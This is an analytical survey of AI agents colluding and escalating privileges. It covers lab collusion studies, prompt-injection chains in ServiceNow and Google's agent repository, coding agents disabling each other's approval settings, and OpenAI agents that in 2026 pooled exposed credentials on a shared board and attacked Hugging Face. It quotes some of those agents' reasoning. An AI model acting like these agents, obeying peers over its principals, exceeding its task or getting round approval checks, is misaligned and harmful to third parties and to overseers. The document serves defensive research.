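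Neither agent accepted without the log in the first episode. By the sixth, every agent had done so at least once, and over all ten episodes 65.0% were collusive. After learning that a rejection had been "wrong", an agent would typically write in its private notes that it should interpret the rule more loosely, then accept in the next episode. In the original study's records, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote such a note before their first acceptance without a log. Luo and colleagues calculated that collusion rates for the ten models in that study ranged from 14% of episodes for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

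Their training method scores an unsupported guess the same whether or not it turns out to be right. Without the log, an agent loses a point for accepting and scores zero for rejecting. With the log, it earns a point for a correct verdict and loses a point for an incorrect one. The method also rewards agents for doing their own tasks correctly, because an earlier version that trained only the reviewing made them worse at those tasks. After 192 practice runs, the collusion rate on new sequences of tasks was 1.0%, and the agents solved 86.5% of their tasks, compared with 87.0% before.

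Luo and colleagues also paired a trained agent with an untrained one. The untrained agent accepted work without the log in 69.0% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when its partner was an exact copy, a difference that could be due to chance. So the untrained agent did not need its partner to be identical or to do the same in return. But the trained partner was still close to a copy, because training had only added a small set of adjustments to the same weights.

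### Replacing one partner with a copy or another model

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, used the same kind of game to test pairs of agents running GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each pair played until both agents had accepted unchecked work in two episodes. Cahyono saved 15 such histories for each model and continued each one under several conditions. In one condition, an agent with no memory replaced one of the partners under the same name, and Cahyono told neither agent about the change.

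When the rewards stopped, the agents that kept their memory continued to accept unchecked work in 73%, 99% and 56% of their verdicts, for the three models in the order above. The fresh copies never accepted unchecked work, even though each had the same weights as its partner and received messages from it. Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion in every case. The record of earlier episodes sustained the collusion, and a copy does not inherit that record unless the harness provides it.

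When the rewards continued, the fresh agents also rejected at first but soon learned to accept. Cahyono tried every combination of the three models, so readers can check whether sharing a model mattered. The table shows how often the fresh agent accepted unchecked work.

| Model of the agent that kept its memory | Fresh GPT-6 Luna | Fresh DeepSeek | Fresh Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 40% | 75% | 40% |
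| DeepSeek | 57% | 79% | 68% |
| Gemini | 33% | 78% | 49% |

Pairs of copies did not consistently accept more often than mixed pairs. The average acceptance rate for pairs of copies minus the average for mixed pairs was +8 points for GPT-6 Luna and Gemini, −6.5 for GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek, and −9 for DeepSeek and Gemini. GPT-6 Luna and Gemini each accepted more often when paired with DeepSeek than with a copy of itself, while DeepSeek accepted about three-quarters of the time with every partner.

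Most of these figures rest on about 75 verdicts, too few to rule out a modest effect in either direction. The agents also reviewed each other's work as equals, with the same permissions. But this is the most direct comparison of copies and other models among these studies, and it does not support the idea that collusion depends on shared weights. Collusion re-formed within five episodes in 69 of the 90 runs with two different models.

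### Three explanations of apparent collusion

A shared goal is one of at least three possible explanations for why two copies break a rule together, and each predicts different behaviour.

The agents may share a goal. Suppose A and B both have the goal of getting Acme's invoice paid today, whatever the approval rules are. B then makes the payment because it furthers that goal, and would try another way if someone blocked the first. The goal could come from training, in which case copies would tend to share it, or from similar prompts, in which case different models could share it too. Zeng and Rudzicz's players fit the second case, since each was instructed to win and formed an alliance with a different model to do so.

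B may instead have learned to help whoever sends it a request. Developers train models to assist users, and training in teams could extend this to other agents. B would then make the payment because A asked, without any interest in whether Acme gets paid. Much of the talk in the private channels in Nakamura and colleagues' experiments looks like this kind of helpfulness. A helpful B would probably also help a different model, and it might even help with a request that interferes with its own task.

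Third, both instances might independently make the same error. A and B might each read the approval policy and wrongly conclude that a supplier's email counts as approval. They would do this even if they had never exchanged a message. Copies are especially prone to this because they share the same weights and so tend to misread the same sentence in the same way.

The agents in Luo and colleagues' experiment mostly fit the third explanation, although "error" is not quite the right word for a decision that the feedback rewards. Each agent wrote its notes privately and received the same kind of feedback as its partner. Only nine of Cahyono's 45 saved histories began with an explicit agreement between the agents. In the other 36, an agent relaxed the rule on its own. Cahyono also removed the limit on message length, which let agents that had been colluding read the full logs, and planted faulty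 work. The agents accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases, which is hard to reconcile with a shared goal of approving bad work.

The same question arises about the OpenAI agents that helped their peers in the 2026 incident. What a company should do also depends on the answer. If the cause is a shared error, clearer rules and better records would help. If it is helpfulness, B could learn to question requests. If it is a shared goal, the company would need limits that work regardless of B's goals.

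### An experiment to tell them apart

None of these studies distinguishes between the three explanations, but a version of the payment example could. Researchers could give B a working payment tool in a test system, have A request a payment that the rules forbid, and record how often B makes it. They could then repeat the test, changing one thing at a time.

| Change to the test | If they share a goal | If B is helpful to peers | If both make the same error |
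|---|---|---|---|
| B gets the same files but no request from A | B still pays | B rarely pays | B still pays |
| B can confirm in an official record that the rules forbid the payment | B still pays | B still pays | B rarely pays |
| A asks for a forbidden payment that does not serve the suspected goal | B rarely pays | B still pays | B still pays |

Each change should sharply reduce payments under only one of the explanations. If payments fall partway in two of the tests, both causes probably contribute. The third test is the hardest to set up, because the researchers have to guess what the goal is. It also needs a second payment that B would misjudge as easily as the first. Otherwise, a drop could mean only that the second payment was more obviously forbidden.

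Researchers can check for a shared error more directly by giving A and B the same files and preventing them from communicating. Suppose each wrongly approves 20% of the forbidden payments. If their mistakes were independent, both would approve 4% of those payments. If both approve 15%, shared errors could explain most of what looks like collusion.

Researchers would have to run every version of the test with both pairs of copies and pairs of different models to find out whether being copies matters. They should also vary what B's prompt says about A, sometimes describing a copy as a different model and a different model as a copy. Soffer and colleagues changed the labels without using real peers, and Cahyono changed the models without labels. Varying both the models and the labels would show whether B responds to which model wrote a message or to how the prompt describes that model.

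B should start with no memory in some runs and with a record of past approvals in others, because a fresh copy and an experienced one behaved very differently in Cahyono's game. The result should come from the payment log, not from what the agents write, because Nakamura and colleagues found that what agents say can differ from what they do.

The test would need about 1,700 independent trials with copies and another 1,700 with mixed pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 13.3% to 16.7% at the usual 5% significance level. That rise is the average effect of an in-group label in the quiz. The researchers would need many different suppliers, rules and requests, because B may make the same decision each time a scenario is repeated.

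## Audits and vulnerability reports from deployed systems

These experiments used systems that researchers had built for the purpose. Security researchers have found similar ways for an agent with fewer permissions to exploit one with more in products that companies already use. Their reports usually describe one successful attack on a product picked because it looked vulnerable. Such a report proves that a shipped design has the flaw, but it doesn't show how often the attack succeeds or how often real attackers use it.

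### Agents that recruit each other in ServiceNow

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets and other internal requests. Its Now Assist agents can read tickets, update records and send emails. In 2025 Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a security company, described how an outsider's text could lead one of these agents to enlist another.

The demonstration uses two agents that come with the product. One reads and categorises tickets, and the other can read, create and update many kinds of records. The attacker has a limited account that can open tickets but cannot read anyone else's, and puts instructions in the description of a new ticket. Later, an administrator asks the first agent to categorise that ticket. The instructions require changing a record, which the first agent has no tool for, so the platform passes the job to the second agent. The second agent copies confidential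 text from another ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker can read it.

In other tests, Costello got the agents to assign the administrator role to an attacker's account and to email data to an outside address. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

#### The default settings

The administrator in this example never connected the two agents. According to AppOmni, three defaults did so:

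- The model behind the agents has to support agent discovery, and both of the models that customers could choose supported it.
- Agents can call only members of their own team, but ServiceNow automatically put all the agents that a customer published to one chat channel in the same team.
- ServiceNow also marked each agent as discoverable when the customer published it.

A component called the Orchestrator then searched the team for the agent best suited to each job. This helps when an agent gets stuck on a legitimate task. But a company that had split its tools between two agents for safety could lose that separation by publishing both to the same chat window.

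#### Whose permissions applied

By default, Now Assist agents act with the permissions of the user who started the interaction. Both agents therefore had the administrator's access, and the first could do less only because it had fewer tools. The access control list worked correctly both when it stopped the attacker from opening the confidential ticket and when it let the administrator's agent open it. *OMNI-LEAK* described the same weakness in the laboratory.

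The two agents probably ran the same model. AppOmni describes a choice of one default model for the agents' conversations, and ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* lists a single model-provider setting for all of them. AppOmni did not test two agents running different models, so its finding is not evidence that sharing a model made the attack easier. The Orchestrator would pass on the job whether or not the agents shared a model.

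#### ServiceNow's answer

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options".

The company reacted differently to another flaw in its AI platform, which let someone who had not logged in impersonate a user. It released security updates for that flaw in October 2025, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability catalogue. A company can fix an impersonation flaw by repairing the check that failed, but there was no obvious line of code to fix after AppOmni's attack because every check had worked as designed.

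The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agent products, lists AppOmni's finding as "risk research, not an incident report". Costello ran the attack on agents he had set up himself and reported no victims. AppOmni also had a commercial interest in the subject, since it announced a product in November 2025 that blocks prompt injection against Now Assist agents (AppOmni, 2025).

AppOmni's main advice was to make powerful tools wait for a user's approval, since the attack works only if the tools run without that approval. It also recommended putting agents in separate teams, so that an agent that reads outsiders' text cannot reach one that changes records.

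#### Limiting an agent's roles

ServiceNow has a further control called role masking, which it had already documented by early November 2025 in ServiceNow's *Role masking in Now Assist AI agents*. An administrator lists the roles that an agent may use. When a user starts the agent, the agent gets

(roles the user holds) ∩ (roles on the agent's list).

With ServiceNow's role masking, a workflow, the agent it starts and the skill that agent uses can each have their own list of allowed roles. Each step can only narrow the set of roles, which is called attenuation. *Enable Role Masking for Agents* lists the default setting as "true" and warns that without role masking, agents inherit all of the user's roles.

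Role masking should stop an agent from making an attacker an administrator, as long as the agent's list leaves out the roles needed for that. It would do less about the copied ticket, because the record agent's list has to include roles that let it read and update tickets for its ordinary work.

Customers can also run an agent as an "AI user", an account with fixed roles of its own. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* says this can give the agent elevated access, and role masking does not apply in this case. According to ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio*, the platform first checks whether the person may start the workflow. If the workflow runs as an AI user and then calls an agent, the platform compares the agent's access control list with the AI user's roles, not the person's. The workflow is then in much the same position as Hardy's compiler,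 and the customer has to rely on it not to request anything that the person should not get.

### A public agent with a trusted account

In the ServiceNow case, the stronger agent used an administrator's permissions. An agent can also give access to a stronger one through its own account. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes such a case in Google's public code repository for the Python version of its Agent Development Kit, which programmers use to build agents.

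One agent in the repository sorted code changes, which anyone could submit, and could comment on and label them. A second agent had more powerful tools, and only trusted contributors could start it, by mentioning it in a comment. But the sorting agent posted its comments through an account with trusted-contributor status. An outsider's text could lead it to post a comment mentioning the second agent, and the repository would then start that agent on the outsider's instructions.

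The repository identified the account correctly, but an account's identity doesn't show whose text prompted the comment. The designers had presumably assumed that a trusted contributor's comment reflects that contributor's wishes. That assumption holds for most people, but not for an agent that reads submissions from strangers.

Lisichkin, of the security company Pillar Security, tested the attack in a replica of the repository. The second agent's credential let it edit other people's comments and post favourable reviews, but not change the code. An attacker could have used these permissions to fake a record of approval for a malicious change. Google hardened the repository but declined to pay a reward, because a maintainer would still have had to accept the change.

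Google had meanwhile added two new automated workflows with the same weakness. The public workflow could trigger another that wrote code and had stronger credentials, including a key to a Google Cloud project. Lisichkin reported this three days after reporting the first problem, and Google removed the workflows within a month. Google rated the danger lower than it first appeared because code went through another internal review before reaching its codebase.

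The second agent in the first report ran on Gemini. Lisichkin does not name the model behind the sorting agent, so it is unclear whether the two agents were copies of the same model.

Pillar calls this the first practical case of one agent being used to attack another in a production system. That is debatable, since AppOmni had described agents recruiting each other in a commercial product the year before, and Lisichkin completed the attack only in a replica. According to the report, other researchers had already made the sorting agent in the live repository print text of their choice, and Lisichkin gave Google a log of other people's injection attempts. Outsiders were probing the first agent, but the log is not evidence that anyone reached the second.

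### Coding agents that change each other's settings

The ServiceNow and Google attacks require one agent to send another a request, but an attack between two coding agents that work in the same folder doesn't require them to communicate.

A coding agent usually keeps a settings file that controls when it must ask the user for permission. In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that planted instructions could get GitHub Copilot to edit its own settings file and turn off these requests. Microsoft fixed the flaw on August 12, 2025, according to *Agentic ProbLLMs* (Rehberger, 2025), which lists Amp Code and AWS Kiro among other agents with the same flaw.

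After vendors prevented agents from changing their own settings, Rehberger pointed out that a project folder often holds the settings of several agents. *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Willison, 2025) summarises the attack. An agent such as Copilot can edit the settings of another, such as Claude Code, which can then edit Copilot's settings. Rehberger said that one agent "frees" another. Copilot and Claude Code are separate products, and the attack does not require them to share a model.

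Suspicious text may never reach the second agent's model, because the agent's harness reads the settings file at startup and applies whatever it contains. Training the model to question requests from other agents would not help, since no agent sends it a request. The harness has no record of who changed the file and treats any change as the owner's.

heise online's *39C3*, a report on Rehberger's talk at a hacker conference in December 2025, notes that vendors had fixed many of these flaws but that the fundamental problem remained.

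### A change that waits for a freer session

Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, describes how an attacker who has influenced a restricted session can plant a change there and wait for a session with more permissions to load it, without having to break out of the restricted session. Kaplan calls this "delayed elevation" and compares it to an old weakness in Windows. PowerShell, a program for typing commands, runs a personal script every time it starts. A program with ordinary rights can alter the script, and the change takes effect with an administrator's rights the next time an administrator opens PowerShell.

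Kaplan tested Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus, and Codex, running a GPT model, so the agents were not copies of one model. By default, Claude Code ran outside a sandbox but asked for approval before sensitive actions. Codex ran in a sandbox, where it could act more freely. Both generally refused to weaken their own security settings, but each would weaken the other's.

When Kaplan put the instructions for both agents in one place, the agents recognised the plan and refused, but they complied when each could see only the part aimed at the other. The sandbox did not prevent this either, because it typically protects an agent's own settings and leaves the rest of the project writable, and another product's settings file looks like an ordinary part of the project. Kaplan gives no number of trials, so the result shows that the attack can work but not how often.

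Copies of one agent would probably behave differently from two different agents. If one session of Claude Code recognises Claude Code's settings file as sensitive, another session with the same weights should too, so sharing a model and a product would close this particular gap. But copies also share the settings file, so a flaw that lets an agent change its own settings could let one instance affect another. When Copilot switched off its own approval requests, the change also applied to later operations, so one restricted session could remove the restrictions on the next.

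In the payment example, instance A might have no payment tool and no way to message B, but still have write access to the folder that holds the settings for B's harness. A planted email could lead A to remove the rule that B must ask a person before changing bank details. The company's records would show that B later made a permitted change under its current settings.

Kaplan considers blocking all writes to settings more durable than relying on the model to refuse them. Both products also let a company keep settings outside the project, where nothing in the project can override them. But neither product does this by default, and the company has to set it up separately for each agent.

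### Allowing a tool and authorising a call

The disclosures above concern particular products, but many companies build their own agents with a framework, a library of code that connects a model to its tools. A weak default in a framework can affect every system built on it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined how three frameworks handle a tool call after the model has produced it.

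The study separates two questions. The first is whether the agent may use a tool at all. If T is the set of tools that the developer gave the agent, the framework checks that the requested tool t is in T. The second is whether the agent may make this particular call. The answer depends on the tool, on the values v that the model filled in, and on the principal p for whom the agent is working, so the check has the form

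allowed(t, v, p).

Mellafe Zuvic calls the first check "capability gating", although access to a tool is not a capability in Hardy's sense, since it carries no right to a specific record. Frameworks often check the format of the values too, but an attacker's account number has the same format as a supplier's, so it passes this check.

In a demonstration by Quarkslab, a security company, a fictional medical assistant running as a single instance of Claude 3 Haiku had a tool that fetched a patient's history by number. The assistant was always allowed to use the tool, but at first no code checked whose records it fetched, so a logged-in patient could get someone else's records by asking for that person's number. The researchers added a rule to the system prompt that limited the assistant to the current patient. This stopped the direct request, but instructions hidden in an uploaded document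 still worked. They then made the tool compare the requested number with the patient's login, and the same attack failed.

Mellafe Zuvic read specific versions of the public source code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service.

| Check made by default | Frameworks that have it |
|---|---|
| Is the tool on the agent's list? | 3 of 3 |
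| Do fixed rules permit this call, with these values? | 0 of 3 |

Stripe's toolkit restricts which actions an agent can take, and the developer can limit the key it uses. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards the amount, the customer and other values as the model wrote them. Stripe's own servers may apply further checks that the audit did not cover.

To confirm the gap, Mellafe Zuvic passed a prepared tool call through LangChain's ordinary code, and the framework executed it, changing a merchant's payout account to an attacker's on a mock payment system. A similar test on LlamaIndex had the same result. Because the prepared call stood in for a model's output, the tests did not involve two agents, and the results apply whichever model a company uses. In the study's companion benchmark of 27 models, cheaper models attempted unauthorised calls about three times as often as flagship models.

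These defaults are arguably not flaws, because the makers of a general-purpose framework cannot know which bank accounts a customer has approved. Developers can add their own checks, as Quarkslab did inside its tool, and an audit of the framework would not detect them. Mellafe Zuvic accepts much of this argument. The study did not attack a live service or claim a specific vulnerability, and it placed responsibility for complete checks on the developer. The 0 of 3 result covers only the frameworks' defaults, and it is unknown how many developers add the checks that those defaults leave to them.

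This distinction explains why splitting tools between A and B protects less than it seems to. When A's message leads B to enter a false account number, the framework checks only whether B has the payment tool.

### Gaps in identity and delegation

Checking a call also requires knowing on whose behalf an agent is acting, which becomes difficult once agents hand work to other agents. *Delegation Without Trust* sets the standard that an agent must not be able to exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it, even if an attacker completely controls the model's output. The paper derives eight requirements from this standard and uses them to score the defaults of the LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen frameworks, as well as the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools.

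| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| R1. Each agent's authority traces back to a grant by a person | no | partly |
| R2. Each delegation can narrow authority but never widen it | no | no |
| R3. A credential works only for the program that received it | no | partly |
| R4. Credentials expire quickly | no | yes |
| R5. Keys change automatically | no | partly |
| R6. Withdrawing authority takes effect promptly | no | partly |
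| R7. A tamper-evident log links every privileged action to its chain of delegation | no | no |
| R8. Code outside the model makes the access decisions | no | partly |

The paper also considers four threats: confused deputies, stolen credentials, agents that gain extra permissions, and compromised subagents with more authority than they need. None of the four systems prevents any of these by default, though MCP partially protects against stolen credentials by tying each credential to one server.

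To produce the scores, the researchers ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. None of these tests used a language model, so they cannot show whether copies of one model behave differently from pairs of different models. A separate comparison of standards in the same paper gives MCP different ratings on three of the eight requirements (R5, R6 and R7), so the MCP column is best treated as approximate.

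The researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product that addresses these gaps. They also tested a default system of their own, which failed against all four threats because they had built it to pass one broad credential to every agent and let the model decide what to permit. The finding about the three frameworks is stronger because anyone can check the public code, and because Mellafe Zuvic separately found the same lack of checks in LangGraph, the one framework that both audits cover. *Delegation Without Trust* notes that none of the frameworks claims to be an authorisation system.

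R3 and R2 matter especially for copies. R3 requires a separate identity for each running program, which A and B do not have if the company runs both under one service account. R2 would prevent an orchestrator from giving a helper more authority than it holds itself. By default in these frameworks, a helper that receives the orchestrator's credential has the same access as the orchestrator, regardless of its list of tools.

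Meeting all eight requirements would still not guarantee that B pays the right account. If the company has properly delegated to B the authority to change any supplier's bank details, B can enter the outsider's account number without exceeding that authority. To prevent this, the delegation would have to limit which account numbers B can enter.

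## How OpenAI's agents acted for one another in 2026

On May 12, 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, and left a note in a software store that other agents could also use: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI published the note that August in a technical report. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) also quotes the agent's reasoning, in which it considered leaving a note and added "but likely no".

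An instance that lacked access wrote the note as a request to any instance that had it. Unlike the attacks on ServiceNow and on Google's repository, the request involved no outsider and no false claim. OpenAI does not report a reply, but from May 13 other agents found similar notes and began leaving their own. Two months later, over a thousand agents were using a similar message board, and hundreds of them joined an attack on another company.

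### One store and one credential

OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and in most training and testing it did not intend the agents to have any contact. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from Artifactory, a package store on its own network. But agents in different sandboxes could also write to this store and read what others had written there.

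OpenAI had also given many of the agents the same credential for the store, so they could leave notes there without exploiting any flaw. Artifactory treated them all as one user, like two instances that share a service account.

In early July, heavy use by the agents brought the store down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes, and removed the shared credential from new runs. On July 8, agents started another board in a part of the rebuilt store that all of them could write to without a login, so they did not need the shared credential that helps explain the May notes. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed an agent using the earlier board. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise how significant the messages were.

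### The scale in July

The July agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with its usual filters against hacking switched off.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the main board between July 8 and 13 and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

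*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an account from the investigating team, describes these agents as "completely separate". No orchestrator had started them as a team. They all started in the same kind of sandbox, so the differences in access that mattered came later, when some agents obtained credentials that others lacked.

On July 9, for example, the agent that had founded the board wanted a restricted dataset and asked whether anyone had credentials for Hugging Face. The next day, another agent found user credentials exposed on the internet (14, by OpenAI's count) and posted them on the board. Later, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent took a different Hugging Face credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of data. These credentials were password capabilities, and the board served as an unintended credential store.

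Some agents did not need a credential. One read data that other agents had copied from Hugging Face's servers, without connecting to those servers itself. It had the authority to read the data but not permission, like Bob with Alice's copies of the password file.

### What the investigators could examine

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI set the period they covered and limited them to seven questions, none about how the behaviour arose in training. They could not run the internal model. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, and it let them quote only thirty snippets of the agents' reasoning, so many published examples are paraphrases. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

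The investigators' data were nearly complete for the days they studied. They traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents whose transcripts they had. But they relied on AI agents to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of which were extremely long. Those agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that the agents had deliberately misled them. The investigators also did not check OpenAI's report, so the account of what happened in May and the explanation based on training come from OpenAI alone.

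### Exact duplicates

Agents on the board sometimes called each other "exact duplicates", meaning that they had the same task, not the same weights. Nearly all of them shared weights, so a term for that would have distinguished very few agents.

The agent that founded the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, a second agent with the same task and much more budget left introduced itself as an exact duplicate and asked for the founder's full notes. The founder handed over its research because the second agent could continue it for longer. The second agent called the founder its predecessor and skipped at least one check because the founder's notes listed it as done.

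The founder also wrongly told the newcomer that the scorer would reject any flag not obtained through the specified flaw. Agents had learned of this rule from the published paper on ExploitGym, but OpenAI's scorer did not enforce it. The agents had already worked out other ways to produce the flags and could have submitted them for full marks. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to get past a check that did not exist, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

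In the payment example, B could make the same kind of mistake by accepting A's summary of the approval policy. B would only have to assume that A had already looked up the policy, whether or not the two trusted each other as copies of the same model.

### How agents passed work down

The newcomer became the board's main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, and nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. OpenAI had given the coordinator a benchmark task but no authority over anyone, so its assignments did not authorize the agents that accepted them to do anything.

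Some assignments could make the recipient fail its own task. The coordinator told long-running agents to find agents with little budget left and recruit them for experiments that might end the recruits' runs. One recruit wrote, "We should obey collective." It later tried to delay, but appears to have gone ahead after another agent pressed it to keep its commitment. Other agents put their own tasks first. One of them, which had proposed one of these experiments, cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting its answer because it judged that the risk outweighed the benefit.

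However, assignments account for only part of the attack. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents tag the reasons for joining found in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of July 11. Each agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
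| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning a favour | 21 |

Between 25 and 46 of the agents cited an assignment or their peers, depending on how many cited both. Nearly all of them also sought information useful for their own task. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the tags carefully, so small differences between the rows mean little.

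*Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that the organisations involved disagree about the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted the benchmark's solutions, whereas METR found that they were more often curious about the scorer. Most agents in the table cited both reasons, which is compatible with either account.

### Unsigned names and unchecked signatures

Any agent could post on the board under any name. On July 13 one agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name, which triggered an action. It attributed the mistake to "handle confusion". A different agent considered the risk in its reasoning that someone might do this on purpose, because "names can be posted by anyone".

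Some agents then began to sign their messages. Each published one key and kept a matching key secret. It used the secret key to compute a signature for each message, which anyone could check with the published key. Within two and a half hours after the first key was published, 19 agents had published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. Most of the attack was over by then, so the agents that joined at its height had relied on unsigned messages.

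A signature could show that two messages were signed with the same key. But nothing outside the board verified the keys, so an agent could claim a name by being the first to publish a key for it. As with Safin and colleagues' signed tokens, a valid signature also did not authorize the signer to approve anything.

The agents checked some signatures, but one agent considered whether to verify a signature, noted that the message looked as if it came from an agent called FreshX, and ran the script. It then reported that it had acted "per SIGNED" authorisation. Wijk and colleagues think it trusted the signature without checking it, though part of its reasoning is unclear. If so, an impostor without the secret key could have misled it by making a message look signed.

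### Approval, refusal and a veto

One agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped, reasoning that its user had asked it to attack the benchmark's program, not Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote, "GO authorization arrived!" and continued.

This resembles the false finance approval in the payment example, except that nobody forged anything. The agent that posted "GO" had no more right to approve the action than the one that was waiting. Other agents also treated the board as a source of permission. One found credentials for a cloud service and reasoned that it could try them because nobody on the board had told agents to hold off.

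A few agents refused to take part. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it, though some may have taken part only briefly. Wijk and colleagues also searched for agents that had considered alerting a human. They found between three and six, but none of them alerted anyone.

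One agent did obey a veto. It had gained access to an email account and considered using it to ask the owner of a private dataset for access. It asked the board for "CONSENT or VETO", and another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The first agent replied, "Clear VETO, do not email." The vetoing agent had found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and helped begin the attack, so it objected to this tactic but not to the attack as a whole.

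The veto shows that an agent could refuse a peer's request and be obeyed, even on a board where nearly every agent ran the same model. But the agents applied the procedure inconsistently. One announced a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came.

### Confusion or cooperation

In most of the attack, the agents cooperated knowingly. They often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One acknowledged this and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues examined only 10 to 30 transcripts for this kind of awareness, so its exact frequency is unknown. They found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its assignment.

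Confusion mattered at particular points, such as the accidental impersonation and the belief about the scorer. The agent that obeyed "GO" was only partly confused. It mistook a peer's message for authorisation, but it had just written down its user's limits. It also already knew that the message came from another agent, so a provenance label would have added no information.

The incident also differs from the payment example because OpenAI had not made any of these agents a privileged deputy. They mostly pooled access that none of them should have had, for a purpose that most of them shared. Some of the laboratory explanations for apparent collusion also fit this incident. A shared goal fits the 97 agents that wanted information about the scorer, helpfulness fits some of the agents that followed assignments, and the false belief about the scorer was a shared error.

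### Impossible tasks

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the incident no OpenAI model had solved 198 of them. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. Not every unsolved task is impossible, and agents with hard tasks may have run for longer, which would have given them more time to find the board. Even so, agents that were stuck were clearly much more likely to use it.

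In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested this first step with 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 in separate containers. Half could not finish their task because their decryption key had supposedly gone to another agent by mistake. One line in a configuration file mentioned a message board. Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted a request for it, the first after about a minute. When the line instead mentioned a read-only copy of the software store, none of the 70 agents posted anything.

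In a larger run with a rule against messaging other workers, 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted anyway. That run also added a sentence about scoring, so the difference between its rate and the smaller run's does not show that the rule backfired.

But no agent gave another a key in any of the runs. None of the 233 agents that held keys opened the board, because they could finish their own work and had no reason to look. The experiment reproduces the request in the May note but not the help that agents gave each other in July, when potential helpers were on the board because they were stuck too. It also shows that a copy that could grant a request may not see it, even though it shares a model with the copy asking.

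### Training and shared weights

Impossible tasks better explain why agents looked for help than why other agents gave it. OpenAI trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and OpenAI's models learn to exchange work through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents without this tool improvised other channels, and training reinforced the behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

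OpenAI had also trained the internal model while the earlier board existed. OpenAI had erased the old notes, so the model's July instances could not read them, but any habit of looking for such a board would have been in the weights of every copy. This is the most plausible way that sharing a model mattered, and it could have happened even if the agents did not recognise one another as copies or care that they were.

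OpenAI's explanation still rests on a correlation, because nobody compared the model with a version that lacked this training. Although 95% of the agents ran one model, this does not settle the matter either, because it could simply reflect how many instances of each model OpenAI launched and how long it let them run.

There is some evidence that shared weights made communication easier. The founder's first message was a cryptic string of abbreviations, and Wijk and colleagues often saw agents understand such messages immediately. They suggest that the agents may have had a common context because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. This would help a copy understand a request, though not necessarily agree to it.

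Agents running different OpenAI models also cooperated. GPT-5.6 Sol agents used the board and took part in the attack. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) also describes a test in which GLM 5.2, a model from another developer, received an impossible task and a board that already contained information about security flaws. GLM 5.2 also used what was on the board to go after the solution on Hugging Face. The test did not involve hundreds of live agents helping one another, but it shows that a model from another developer can also act on what it finds on such a board.

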